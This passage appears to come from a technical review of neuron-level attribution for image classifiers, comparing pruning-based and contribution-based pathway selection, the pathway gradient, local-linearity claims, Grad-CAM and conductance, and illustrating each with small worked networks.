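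The pruning objective compares only outputs, not the computations that produce them. Removing a neuron changes the input to the next layer, which can activate a neuron that the removed one had kept below its threshold. Khakzar and colleagues call a neuron dead if its activation on the original input is zero, and they consider a pathway undesirable if it contains dead neurons that pruning activated.

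To show that the objective permits such pathways, they wrote a greedy algorithm that deliberately looks for them:

1. Score every neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient.
2. Remove the neuron or neurons with the lowest score, skipping any whose score is zero.
3. Recompute the scores in the pruned network, and repeat until only the allowed number of neurons remains.

The second step deliberately introduces a flaw by leaving dead neurons in place while removing active neurons around them. An ordinary greedy algorithm would remove the dead neurons first because they score zero.

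A network with four neurons is enough to see the effect. Suppose two neurons in the first layer, p and q, both output 1. The second layer and the output are

- u = ReLU(0.9·p + 0.1·q)
- d = ReLU(p − 2·q)
- y = u + 0.1·d

On the original input, u is 1, d is dead because its input is −1, and y is 1. The scores are 0.9 for p, 0.1 for q, 1 for u and 0 for d. If κ is 3, an ordinary greedy algorithm removes d and leaves p, q and u, with an output of 1. The flawed algorithm skips d and removes q. Without q, u falls to 0.9, and the input to d rises to 1, which switches d on. The output is still 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Both sets of three neurons satisfy the objective perfectly, but the second includes a neuron that contributed nothing to the original output.

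Khakzar and colleagues then compared selection methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons for each image. About 69% of the neurons that the flawed greedy algorithm kept were originally dead, compared with about 8% for Distillation Guided Routing with gates starting at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways drifted much further from the originally active neurons. Random gates rescale activations throughout the network before the search begins, which probably explains much of the drift.

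The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it shows what the objective allows, not what a sensible pruning method usually finds. The 8% is a fairer figure for the published method, though Khakzar and colleagues describe the method as having one gate per neuron, while the original has one per channel. The test also isn't evidence for their own scores, because those are zero for every dead neuron by definition.

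In a poster about the work, Khakzar and colleagues also report that different pruning methods select pathways that do not overlap, and conclude that many pathways satisfy the objective. This supports their objection more directly, because if very different sets of neurons can all reproduce the output, reproducing it isn't enough to identify the neurons that the original network used. Routing with gates starting at 1 was an exception among the pruning methods, since its pathways resembled those chosen by contribution. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is why Wang, Su and colleagues had found meaningful pathways.

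### Decoding a pathway into an image

If a pathway carries the important information in a photograph, we should be able to recover some of that information from the pathway alone. Khakzar and colleagues tested this with feature visualisation, which freezes the network's weights and adjusts an artificial image to maximise the output. They used standard techniques to keep the optimisation from producing meaningless patterns that also give a high output.

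Their example is a photograph of figs. The optimisation produced generic features of the class "fig" with the full network, and something similar to the whole photograph with only the neurons that were active on it. When they restricted the network to 2% of its neurons, the pathways selected by contribution produced the figs without the rest of the scene. Most of the pruning pathways produced images resembling noise, again with the exception of routing with gates starting at 1.

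In a related test on a photograph of a bird, they visualised the top-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer of each pathway, this time using the whole network. For both contribution scores, the neuron responded to features of a bird's eye. For routing with gates starting at 1, it responded to feathers, and for the other pruning methods, it responded to patterns unrelated to the photograph. These pictures illustrate the difference well, but readers have to judge them by eye, and there are too few to show how often the difference appears.

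### Two ways to score a neuron

The most direct score for a neuron is its marginal contribution, the change in the output when its activation is set to zero. Measuring this exactly requires one run of the network per neuron, or more than thirteen million runs of VGG-16 for one photograph. The exact Shapley value would require one run for every subset of the neurons in a layer. Khakzar and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

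NeuronMCT, short for "marginal contribution Taylor", multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation and drops the sign:

c = |a · ∂Φ/∂a|.

It assumes that the slope at the current activation stays the same down to zero. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in the network.

The assumption fails when the slope changes as the neuron's output is reduced to zero. Suppose a neuron outputs a = 1.01 and the next one computes ReLU(a − 1). Removing the first neuron lowers the output by only 0.01, but its score is 1.01. Or suppose the neuron outputs 2 and the rest of the network caps that value at 1. The slope is zero, so the score is also zero, although removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes both kinds of failure, overshooting and saturation.

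Dhamdhere and colleagues also measured how well such scores predict the effect of removal in a real network. In an Inception image classifier, they took the ten top-scoring channels for each of 100 ImageNet images, switched them off one at a time, and compared the drop in the output with the score. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance (their own score, based on integrated gradients), and 0.07 for activation alone, so how strongly a channel responds barely predicts how much the output depends on it. They caution that removing channels one at a time is much like taking a gradient, which favours activation times gradient in this comparison. But NeuronMCT is meant to approximate the effect of this kind of removal, so the result supports the approximation, though it doesn't show that removal is the right measure of importance.

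NeuronIntGrad applies the idea of integrated gradients to neurons. It averages the gradient as the activation grows from zero to its actual value:

c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa; x)/∂a dα.

Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. For the neuron capped at 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the neuron's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

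The formula can be read in two ways that give different scores. As Khakzar and colleagues write it, only one neuron's activation changes while the others keep their values. The integral then equals the neuron's exact marginal contribution, because integrating the slope from zero to the neuron's current value gives the total change in the output. But they also say that the scores in each layer satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to Φ(x) − Φ(aⁱ ← 0), the difference between the output and the output with every neuron in layer i set to zero. That holds only if all the neurons in the layer grow from zero together.

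Suppose two neurons both output 1 and feed into 2·ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1), the same function that h1 contributes to the small network's output. Scaling one neuron at a time gives each a score of 2, for a total of 4. Scaling them together gives each a score of 1, as integrated gradients did for x1 and x2, and the total matches the output of 2. The version with completeness needs a separate path for each layer, which multiplies the 50 steps by the number of layers.

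The small network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons, so the choice of scoring method doesn't change their scores. At (1, 1, 1), both neurons have an activation of 1, and their gradients are 2 and 0.2, so removal, NeuronMCT and both versions of NeuronIntGrad give h1 a score of 2 and h2 a score of 0.2.

### One ranking for the whole network

The remaining step is to choose a sparsity level, the share of neurons to discard, and find the threshold score c_κ that separates them from the neurons to keep. A neuron joins the pathway if its score c ≥ c_κ. At 50% sparsity, the small network keeps h1 and discards h2. The method does not determine the right sparsity. Khakzar and colleagues mostly use 90% for VGG-16 and 70% for ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier.

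NeuronIntGrad and NeuronMCT both rank all neurons in one list instead of ranking each layer separately. The justification given for NeuronIntGrad is completeness, since the scores in every layer add up to a change in the same output. For NeuronMCT, the argument is that each score is itself a change in the output, so the scores are comparable by definition.

Although scores in all layers share a unit, their average size can differ between layers. The total divided among a layer's neurons varies because Φ(aⁱ ← 0) depends on the biases after layer i. The number of neurons also varies. On a standard photograph, the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million neurons and the last has about 100,000, so if both layers had the same total, the average score in the first would be 32 times smaller. A single threshold can therefore favour late layers even when early ones matter just as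 much, unless a few early neurons account for most of their layer's total. The two scores also disagree most in the early layers, and Khakzar and colleagues found that the two scores' pathways overlapped increasingly towards the output.

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a reason to distrust comparisons of neuron scores across layers. They used integrated gradients to score single neurons in two 12-layer vision transformers with almost identical structure. One had first learned from labelled images and the other from reconstructing hidden parts of images, and both had then trained on ImageNet classification. The distribution of high-scoring neurons across layers in one was almost the reverse of that in the other. The authors argue that information has to pass through every layer, so each should contain at least one significant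 neuron. Their method goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron from each that most increases a joint score for the whole chain.

The models learned from different tasks, so the inversion may reflect a real difference between them and doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The concern about connection still applies to Khakzar and colleagues' method, because a threshold on individual scores doesn't check that the selected neurons connect to one another or that every layer contains at least one.

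### Neurons that lower the output

A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, but it can still lower the output if the weights after it are negative. NeuronMCT takes the absolute value of such an inhibitory neuron's score, while NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign.

Suppose the small network had a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x3), with an output weight of −1. At (1, 1, 1) the output would be 2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2. NeuronMCT gives scores of 2, 0.2 and 1, so a pathway of two neurons contains h1 and h3. NeuronIntGrad gives 2, 0.2 and −1, so its pathway contains h1 and h2. The first pathway has the neurons that the output depends on most, whether they raise or lower it, while the second has only neurons that raise it. Either can be useful, but some of the difference between the two methods' maps may come solely from how they treat the sign of a score.

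Inhibition is common in trained image networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure the contributions of hidden neurons in ResNet-50. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have equally large negative ones at others, but this correlation weakened towards the output. Ranking neurons by signed contribution would therefore exclude many influential ones in the early layers. They also note that activation times gradient is prone to noise because it uses the slope at a single point.

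An active neuron can also score close to zero because its effects cancel. If it raises the output by 3 through one later neuron and lowers it by 3 through another, both methods give it a score of zero, as if it had no effect. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They apply integrated gradients to each chain of neurons from input to output, so a neuron's score is the sum over all the chains that pass through it.

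Liu and colleagues studied a neuron in the first of three hidden layers that was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". It reached that output through 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes. Some raised the output and others lowered it, and the two large totals nearly cancelled. A neuron can therefore have a low score even when the total positive and negative effects passing through it are large. A pathway selected by neuron scores would leave out this neuron and all the routes through it. The example doesn't show how common such cancellation is, because Liu and colleagues chose the neuron for being often active while its activation was a poor predictor of its contribution.

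### The dead-neuron lemma

Khakzar and colleagues support their view of dead neurons with a lemma that a neuron with zero activation has a Shapley value of zero. The players are the neurons of one layer, and removing a neuron sets its activation to zero. Removing a dead neuron therefore changes nothing, whichever other neurons are present. Their printed Shapley formula mistakenly divides by the number of neurons instead of its factorial, but the proof still holds because every term is zero.

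The proof is correct, but it depends entirely on using zero as the baseline. If "absent" meant an activation of 1, a dead neuron would differ from its baseline and could have a large Shapley value.

The argument for using zero as a neuron's baseline rests on how ReLU networks represent images. Only a small share of the neurons are active on any one image, and researchers have found that many neurons detect patterns such as curves or circles. If a positive activation means that a neuron has detected its pattern, then zero means that the pattern is missing. This makes zero a natural baseline for a neuron, unlike black for a pixel.

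This applies to h1 in the small network. At (1, 0, 1), h1 is dead because x2 is missing, so its zero correctly shows that the combination it detects is absent. It contributes nothing to the output of 0.2, so a pathway can leave it out without losing anything.

### A neuron that matters because it is off

The argument fails for a neuron that switches off when a feature is present. The OR-like network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation contains one:

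s = 1 − r, where r = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

With both features absent, the neuron r is 1 and the output s is 0. With both present, at (1, 1), the input to r is −1, so r falls to 0, which raises s to 1.

The slope of s with respect to r is −1, but r's activation is 0. NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad both multiply by the activation, so NeuronMCT gives r a score of |0 × (−1)| = 0 and NeuronIntGrad also gives it 0. No neuron has a positive score, so the pathway is empty. Pruning doesn't help, because removing r leaves the output at 1 and the empty pathway satisfies the objective perfectly. But the output depends on the features, and integrated gradients on the inputs gives them 0.5 each.

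Completeness holds in both cases, but for different comparisons. The input scores sum to the difference between s at (1, 1) and s at (0, 0), which is 1. The neuron's score equals the difference between s at (1, 1) and s with r set to zero, which is 0 because r is already zero at (1, 1). The features themselves put this network's neurons at zero, so that state doesn't represent an image with nothing in it.

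DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the problem by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline input instead of with zero. The activation of r is 1 on the baseline and 0 on the input, a change of −1. Multiplying this change by the output weight of −1 gives r a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. If neuron selection used this score, r would be in the pathway.

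### Neurons that respond to absences

Recent work suggests that similar neurons are common in image classifiers. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and something else to keep it active when the concept is missing. That can be another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the neuron's bias. In the OR-like network, r has negative connections from x1 and x2 and a bias of 1, so it encodes the absence of both.

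The absence of a feature can be evidence for a class. For example, a classifier can label a photograph "Irish setter" partly because it doesn't contain another breed's snout. Hesse and colleagues found several channels in ResNet-50 that responded to features of one class and were suppressed by features of a closely related class. One of these channels separated Border Collies from Leonbergers.

To measure suppression more broadly, they took each channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a small patch into a corner of each image, either a random patch or one of the patches that activated the channel least. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper variant of VGG-16, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least activating ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively.

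The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in an image transformer. Nearly every late channel therefore has some pattern that suppresses it, though suppression was much weaker in the middle layers of ResNet-50. These figures don't measure how often a suppressed neuron changes a prediction, which determines how much a pathway loses by leaving out dead neurons.

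A neuron that encodes the absence of a concept can mislead neuron-guided attribution in two ways. If the image contains the concept, the neuron may be inactive, so the method never selects it. If the image lacks the concept, the neuron may be active and score highly, but the method can't trace the absence to any pixels and can highlight only the features that keep the neuron active. Ordinary attribution to pixels has the second problem too. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. For the output meaning "no green pixel", integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which did not affect the correct answer.

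They address this by computing the attribution for one class on images of other classes. In an image that contained a green pixel, the map for the "no green pixel" class gave that pixel a negative score, which showed what the output depended on.

Researchers who examine only the features present in an image can miss what a network has learned from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the network during training if the patch receives attribution for the correct class, "benign". The corrected network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the patch appeared beside them, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the patch's attribution for "malignant" as well raised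 the figure to 43%.

A neuron-guided method could give credit to neurons that the input switched off if it compared each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline image, as DeepLIFT does. But someone would have to choose the baseline, and if they chose a black image, it is unclear whether black means "absent". Khakzar and colleagues had hoped to avoid this problem by moving from pixels to neurons.

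## From a selected pathway to a map of important pixels

Khakzar and colleagues turn a pathway into an attribution map by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, letting it flow only through the pathway's neurons. They call the result the pathway gradient.

### The algorithm

1. Run the network on the image and record every neuron's activation.
2. Score every neuron with NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad.
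3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores: 30% of them in ResNet-50, or 10% in VGG-16.
4. Replace every other neuron with a constant equal to its recorded activation.
5. Backpropagate from the output to the pixels. The gradient at each pixel is its score.

A neuron frozen in step 4 still sends its value forward, so the network's output stays the same. But because that value is now a constant, no gradient passes back through the neuron. When a signal r reaches a neuron during the backward pass, the neuron passes on r if it is active and in the pathway, and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation also adds a condition to the ordinary backward pass, but its condition depends on the sign of r, not on how much the neuron contributes.

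At 50% sparsity, the pathway of the small network contains only h1. The neuron h2 becomes the constant 1, and the network becomes

f̂ = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2.

At (1, 1, 1) the output is still 2.2, but the gradient changes from (2, 2, 0.2) to (2, 2, 0). x3 disappears from the map, and the scores of x1 and x2 stay the same.

These pixel scores are slopes, so they don't satisfy completeness, whichever formula selected the neurons. The neuron scores only determine which neurons pass the gradient on, so a neuron just above the threshold passes on all of it and one just below passes on none.

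Selection can still change which features rank highest. Suppose x3 were 20 instead of 1. Then h2 would output 20 and add 4 to the output, twice as much as h1. The plain gradient would still be (2, 2, 0.2), which ranks x3 last. The pathway would contain h2 instead of h1, and the map would be (0, 0, 0.2). Because a neuron's score includes its activation, the map partly reflects how much a feature contributes as well as how steeply the output responds to it. However, the map would assign zero to x1 and x2, which together produce a third of the output.

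### Removing neurons instead of freezing them

In their 2019 method, PruneGrad, Khakzar and colleagues set the unselected neurons to zero. To avoid trying every subset of neurons, they assumed that removing a group changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each neuron alone. They then estimated each of those changes with the NeuronMCT score, where n is the neuron's activation:

|f(x) − f_pruned(x)| ≈ Σ |n · ∂f/∂n|, summed over the removed neurons.

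Under this approximation, the best neurons to remove are the ones with the lowest scores.

The approximation fails when neurons are redundant. If the output is min(1, n1 + n2) and both neurons output 1, the output's slope with respect to each neuron is zero. The formula therefore predicts that removing both won't change the output, but removing them lowers it from 1 to 0.

PruneGrad takes two backward passes, one to score all the neurons and one to compute the pruned network's gradient with respect to the pixels. The pathway gradient takes the same amount of computation if NeuronMCT selects the neurons, and much more if NeuronIntGrad does.

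Removing neurons can also switch off a neuron that the method meant to keep. Suppose p1, p2 and p3 each copy one positive feature and feed into

t = ReLU(0.6·p1 + 0.4·p2 + 0.4·p3 − 0.7),

which is also the output. When all three features are 1, t is 0.7. The NeuronMCT scores are 0.7 for t, 0.6 for p1 and 0.4 for each of the others, so a pathway of two neurons contains t and p1. If we remove p2 and p3, the input to t falls to −0.1, t switches off and every feature scores 0. If we freeze them instead, t stays on and the scores are (0.6, 0, 0).

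In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues chose freezing because it leaves every neuron's input unchanged. They did not compare freezing with removal on the same images, so it is unclear how often removal causes this problem in a real network.

### PruneGrad as a search for influential pixels

Khakzar and colleagues also interpret PruneGrad as a search for the small change to the image that most increases the output of the pruned network:

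maximise f_pruned(x + δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ < Δ.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its length and Δ is the limit on that length. If Δ is small enough, the best δ points along the gradient. In the small network without h2, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 2, 0), so the best change raises x1 and x2 equally and leaves x3 unchanged.

Pruning comes before the search because there are too many ways to raise the output of a full network. Adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for a person to notice, can alter a prediction by activating neurons that played no part in the original one. In the pruned network, a change to the image can affect the output only through neurons that mattered for the original image.

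Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, provide evidence that such detours are a real problem. They searched for the order of revealing an image's pixels that restores the original prediction fastest. They then switched off enough of the late channels that supported the full-image prediction to halve its probability. In convolutional networks, the optimised orders kept about 80% of their score, so most of the restored prediction came through other channels.

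Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradient that guides the search and leaves the forward pass unchanged. One version blocks updates that would raise the activation of a neuron that was inactive on the original image. A stricter version blocks any update that would move a neuron further from its original activation. They report that both versions restored the dependence on the original channels, and that the stricter one lowered the search's score more.

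To check whether a single gradient could adequately replace the search, Khakzar and colleagues ran the full search with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds a limit. They used 20 steps of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.1. The resulting maps scored about the same as PruneGrad's on all three of their benchmarks, including ROAR, but took roughly ten times as much computation.

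The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used for ROAR, has 3,072 colour values. A total change of 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 0.002, so the search stays very close to the original image. Similar benchmark scores also don't show that the two maps highlight the same pixels.

A variant of the experiment supports pruning more clearly. On the unpruned network, the search mostly changed pixels that ROAR rated as unimportant. Removing only the dead neurons, about half of the network, led the search to more important pixels. The gradient at the original image never passes through dead neurons, so removing them cannot have improved that gradient. The improvement must have come from later steps, where the search could otherwise have switched dead neurons on.

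### How the map changes with the pruning level

Without pruning, PruneGrad's map is the plain gradient, which highlights many areas of the background. As Khakzar and colleagues pruned more neurons, the highlights moved towards the object. They could remove about half the neurons without changing the output, but removing more than 80% changed it substantially. ROAR scores improved with moderate pruning and got worse again at 95% pruning.

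Much of the early pruning removes only dead neurons and doesn't change the map. If half of a network's neurons are dead, pruning to 70% sparsity removes only 40% of the active ones.

The 2019 paper chose the pruning level by allowing an average output change of 15% on 1,000 validation images, which gave 70% for ResNet-50. The pathway gradient also uses 70% for ResNet-50, but this criterion can't justify that choice, because freezing neurons never changes the output at the original image, even if we freeze all of them and get a blank map. For VGG-16, the pathway gradient uses 90%, which is in the range that the 2019 paper describes as excessive for removing neurons.

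Khakzar and colleagues present a series of maps at increasing sparsity and interpret what remains as increasingly critical. They give no rule for choosing the sparsity level. In the small network, the series is (2, 2, 0.2), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A feature keeps its full slope until the method freezes a neuron on one of its routes, so the level at which a feature disappears is a better indicator of its importance than its brightness.

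The backward pass can also stop at a hidden layer, before reaching the pixels. For this variant, Khakzar and colleagues add up the sizes of the gradients over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to match the image, which gives coarser maps for deeper layers.

### The local-linearity argument

A linear function's gradient describes the effect of a change of any size. A deep network's gradient may be quite different a short distance from the image, which makes it a doubtful explanation. The attribution method SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. Khakzar and colleagues argue that a pathway's gradient doesn't need averaging because the pathway is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is constant within some distance of the image.

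The argument uses the network's activation pattern, a list of which neurons are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. The pattern changes when the input z to some neuron crosses zero. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, proved that the distance from the image to the nearest change is the smallest value, over all neurons, of

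|z| / ‖∇z‖.

∇z is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the features, and its length ‖∇z‖ is the fastest rate at which z can change as the image changes. Dividing |z| by this rate gives the distance from the image at which z reaches zero.

At (1, 1, 1) in the small network, h1 has z = 1 and ∇z = (1, 1, 0), so its boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. The boundary of h2 is 1 away. The network is therefore linear within about 0.71 of this point.

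Khakzar and colleagues state two propositions about the network with frozen neurons:

- **Proposition 4:** if every neuron in the pathway is active, the network is linear within some positive radius of the image.
- **Proposition 5:** pathways selected by NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad with a threshold above zero meet this condition.

The proof uses the fact that a frozen neuron is a constant, so it has no boundary to cross. Every neuron in the pathway is active, so its z is positive and its boundary is a positive distance away. There are finitely many neurons, so the smallest of these distances is also positive. Proposition 5 follows because both formulas give dead neurons a score of zero, which excludes them from the pathway.

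### What the propositions add

An ordinary ReLU network almost always has this property too. A neuron with a negative input is also some distance from its boundary, so the radius is zero only if some neuron's input is exactly zero. Images for which this happens lie on the boundaries between linear regions, and these boundaries have no volume. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the gradient of ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, as constant within each region and defined almost everywhere. Khakzar and colleagues say in their poster that the original network, unlike the pathway, "is not locally linear", but this is true only on the boundaries.

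The small network is on a boundary at (1, 0, 1), where the input to h1 is exactly 0. Raising x1 slightly switches h1 on, but lowering it has no effect, so no single slope describes both directions. The pathway leaves h1 out because its activation is 0, and the remaining network, 0.2·ReLU(x3), is linear within a radius of 1. The propositions add something here, but the pathway is linear only because it ignores the effect of raising x1.

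The propositions also don't distinguish pathways selected by contribution from those selected by pruning. Khakzar and colleagues say that pruning pathways aren't guaranteed to be linear, since they can contain dead neurons. But if we freeze the neurons outside such a pathway, a dead neuron inside it keeps its original input, so the radius is still positive unless that input is exactly zero.

A positive radius can be too small to matter. Lee and colleagues measured a median radius of 0.0006 in an ordinary four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, and all 10,000 test images lay in different linear regions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to one pixel of an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is more than six times that radius.

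Freezing neurons can enlarge the region by removing nearby boundaries. At (1, 1, 0.1), the boundary of h2 is 0.1 away, so freezing h2 increases the radius from 0.1 to 0.71.

Freezing can also shrink the region. For example, the network y = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.9x)) has one input feature. Its output is 0.1x for positive x, so at x = 1 the slope is 0.1 and the nearest boundary is at 0, a distance of 1. NeuronIntGrad gives the neuron ReLU(0.9x) a negative score because it lowers the output. If the pathway keeps only the other two neurons, this one is frozen at 0.9, its value at x = 1, and the network becomes ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.9). The slope at x = 1 is now 1, ten times the original, and the nearest boundary is only 0.1 away. Freezing one of two neurons that nearly cancel each other can therefore make the gradient less accurate and less stable.

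Experiments on ordinary networks suggest how much effect dropping neurons might have. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. If this rule held for VGG-16, which has more than thirteen million neurons, the distance would be around a ten-millionth. Keeping a tenth of the neurons would raise it to around a millionth, still far smaller than any change a person could make to a photograph.

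This is only a rough guess, because VGG-16 is much larger and has a different structure, and a pathway is not a random sample of neurons. High-scoring neurons tend to have large activations, which usually puts them further from their boundaries, so the actual gain could be larger.

The propositions also apply only to ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes smooth activation functions such as GELU as the norm in modern designs, and networks that use them generally have no exactly linear regions.

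### Are the gradients more stable in practice?

The size of a linear region measures stability only indirectly, because crossing a boundary switches one neuron and may hardly change the gradient. Lee and colleagues found that region size and gradient stability do not always change together. They developed a training method that enlarges linear regions, and on handwritten digits it increased the median radius from 0.0006 to 0.0092 without reducing accuracy. Computing the radius for larger photographs required too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed at random points near each image. An approximate version of their training method reduced the median change in an 18-layer ResNet by only 6%, from 777 to 732.

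The pathway gradient needs a similar test. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a suitable measure called sensitivity-max. This is the largest change in an input's attribution, relative to a normalising factor, across 50 random changes of a fixed small size to that input. Researchers could compute it for the plain and pathway gradients on the same images, at several sizes of change. A clearly lower value for the pathway gradient would support the claim of stability, provided its maps still depended on the image and were not merely emptier.

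The test would have to select a new pathway for each altered image, as the method does in use. The propositions assume a fixed pathway, but small changes in the image can move neurons across the selection threshold. In the small network with x1 = x2 = 1, h1 scores 2 and h2 scores 0.2·x3, so h2 overtakes h1 when x3 rises above 10. At 50% sparsity, the map is (2, 2, 0) when x3 is 9.9 and (0, 0, 0.2) when it is 10.1. The plain gradient is (2, 2, 0.2) at both points. Here, selecting a pathway creates an instability that the original network doesn't have. Running the test with a fixed pathway as well would show how much of any instability comes from selection.

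Khakzar and colleagues ran neither version of this test. Their closest evidence is the 2019 comparison with projected gradient descent. If the pruned network's gradient had changed sharply within a distance of 0.1, the search would probably have followed a different direction from the original gradient, and its maps might have scored differently. But that comparison used removal instead of freezing and kept the pathway fixed throughout each search.

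## Other attribution methods that work through neurons

The pathway gradient keeps the highest-scoring neurons and freezes the rest. Three older methods (Grad-CAM, conductance and FullGrad) keep every neuron and give each a share of the explanation.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer applies each of its channels at every position of a grid laid over the image. The resulting grid of activations is the channel's feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain a class score y by adding up the feature maps of one late layer. Each map Aᵏ gets a single weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all Z positions:

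αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ )

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to things like object parts and still have a position in the image. But that position is coarse: VGG-16 has a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-by-224 photograph. Enlarging the Grad-CAM map adds no detail, so they multiply the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to recover some. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture whichever animal it is explaining, so Grad-CAM supplies the region and guided backpropagation supplies details such as the cat's stripes.

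Grad-CAM assumes that a neuron's position in the grid shows which part of the image it depends on, instead of tracing the neuron back to pixels as the pathway gradient does. However, a neuron in a late layer receives signals from an area much larger than its own grid cell.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel. Suppose a channel's activations at two positions are 3 and 1, and the gradients there are 1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so the channel disappears from the map. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 3 and −1. This is the NeuronMCT formula with the signs kept.

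### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed conductance to measure how much of an integrated gradients score flows through each neuron. A feature can affect the output only through the neurons of a hidden layer, so the chain rule splits its gradient into one part per neuron. The conductance of neuron h for feature i is

Condᵢ(h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both slopes measured along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

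In the small network, h1 is active for the second half of that line. There the output's slope with respect to h1 is 2, and the slope of h1 with respect to x1 is 1. So x1 sends 2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1 through h1. The full table is:

| Feature | Through h1 | Through h2 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Each row adds up to the feature's IG score, and each column adds up to the neuron's total conductance. The neuron totals in any one layer sum to the change in the output, so completeness holds at every layer. An ordinary IG map contains only the IG scores in the last column, so it doesn't show that x1 and x2 act through the same neuron.

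A column drawn as an image shows which pixels a neuron used. In the Inception classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found one channel that responded to glare and another that responded to red areas, each in photographs of several classes. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, they found three channels with high conductance for the input "this is not good", mainly from the words "not good". Among about 4,000 other sentences, many of those with high conductance for these channels contained a negation or a qualified judgement, though some were unrelated. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network has channels dedicated to negation, but their evidence is a short list of example sentences.

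High-conductance channels matter to predictions. Switching off an average of 3.7 of Inception's 5,484 channels, chosen by conductance, was enough to change the prediction for an image.

Conductance and NeuronIntGrad both integrate gradients, but along different paths. NeuronIntGrad scales activations directly from zero to their current values, while conductance scales the input and lets the activations follow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a neuron's total conductance equals

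∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(dh/dα) dα,

which adds up each small change in the neuron's activation, multiplied by the output's slope at that point.

The difference matters for neurons that switch off, such as r in the OR-like network s = 1 − r. NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad give r a score of 0, but its total conductance is (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same as its DeepLIFT score. Like DeepLIFT, conductance needs a baseline image to give r a nonzero score.

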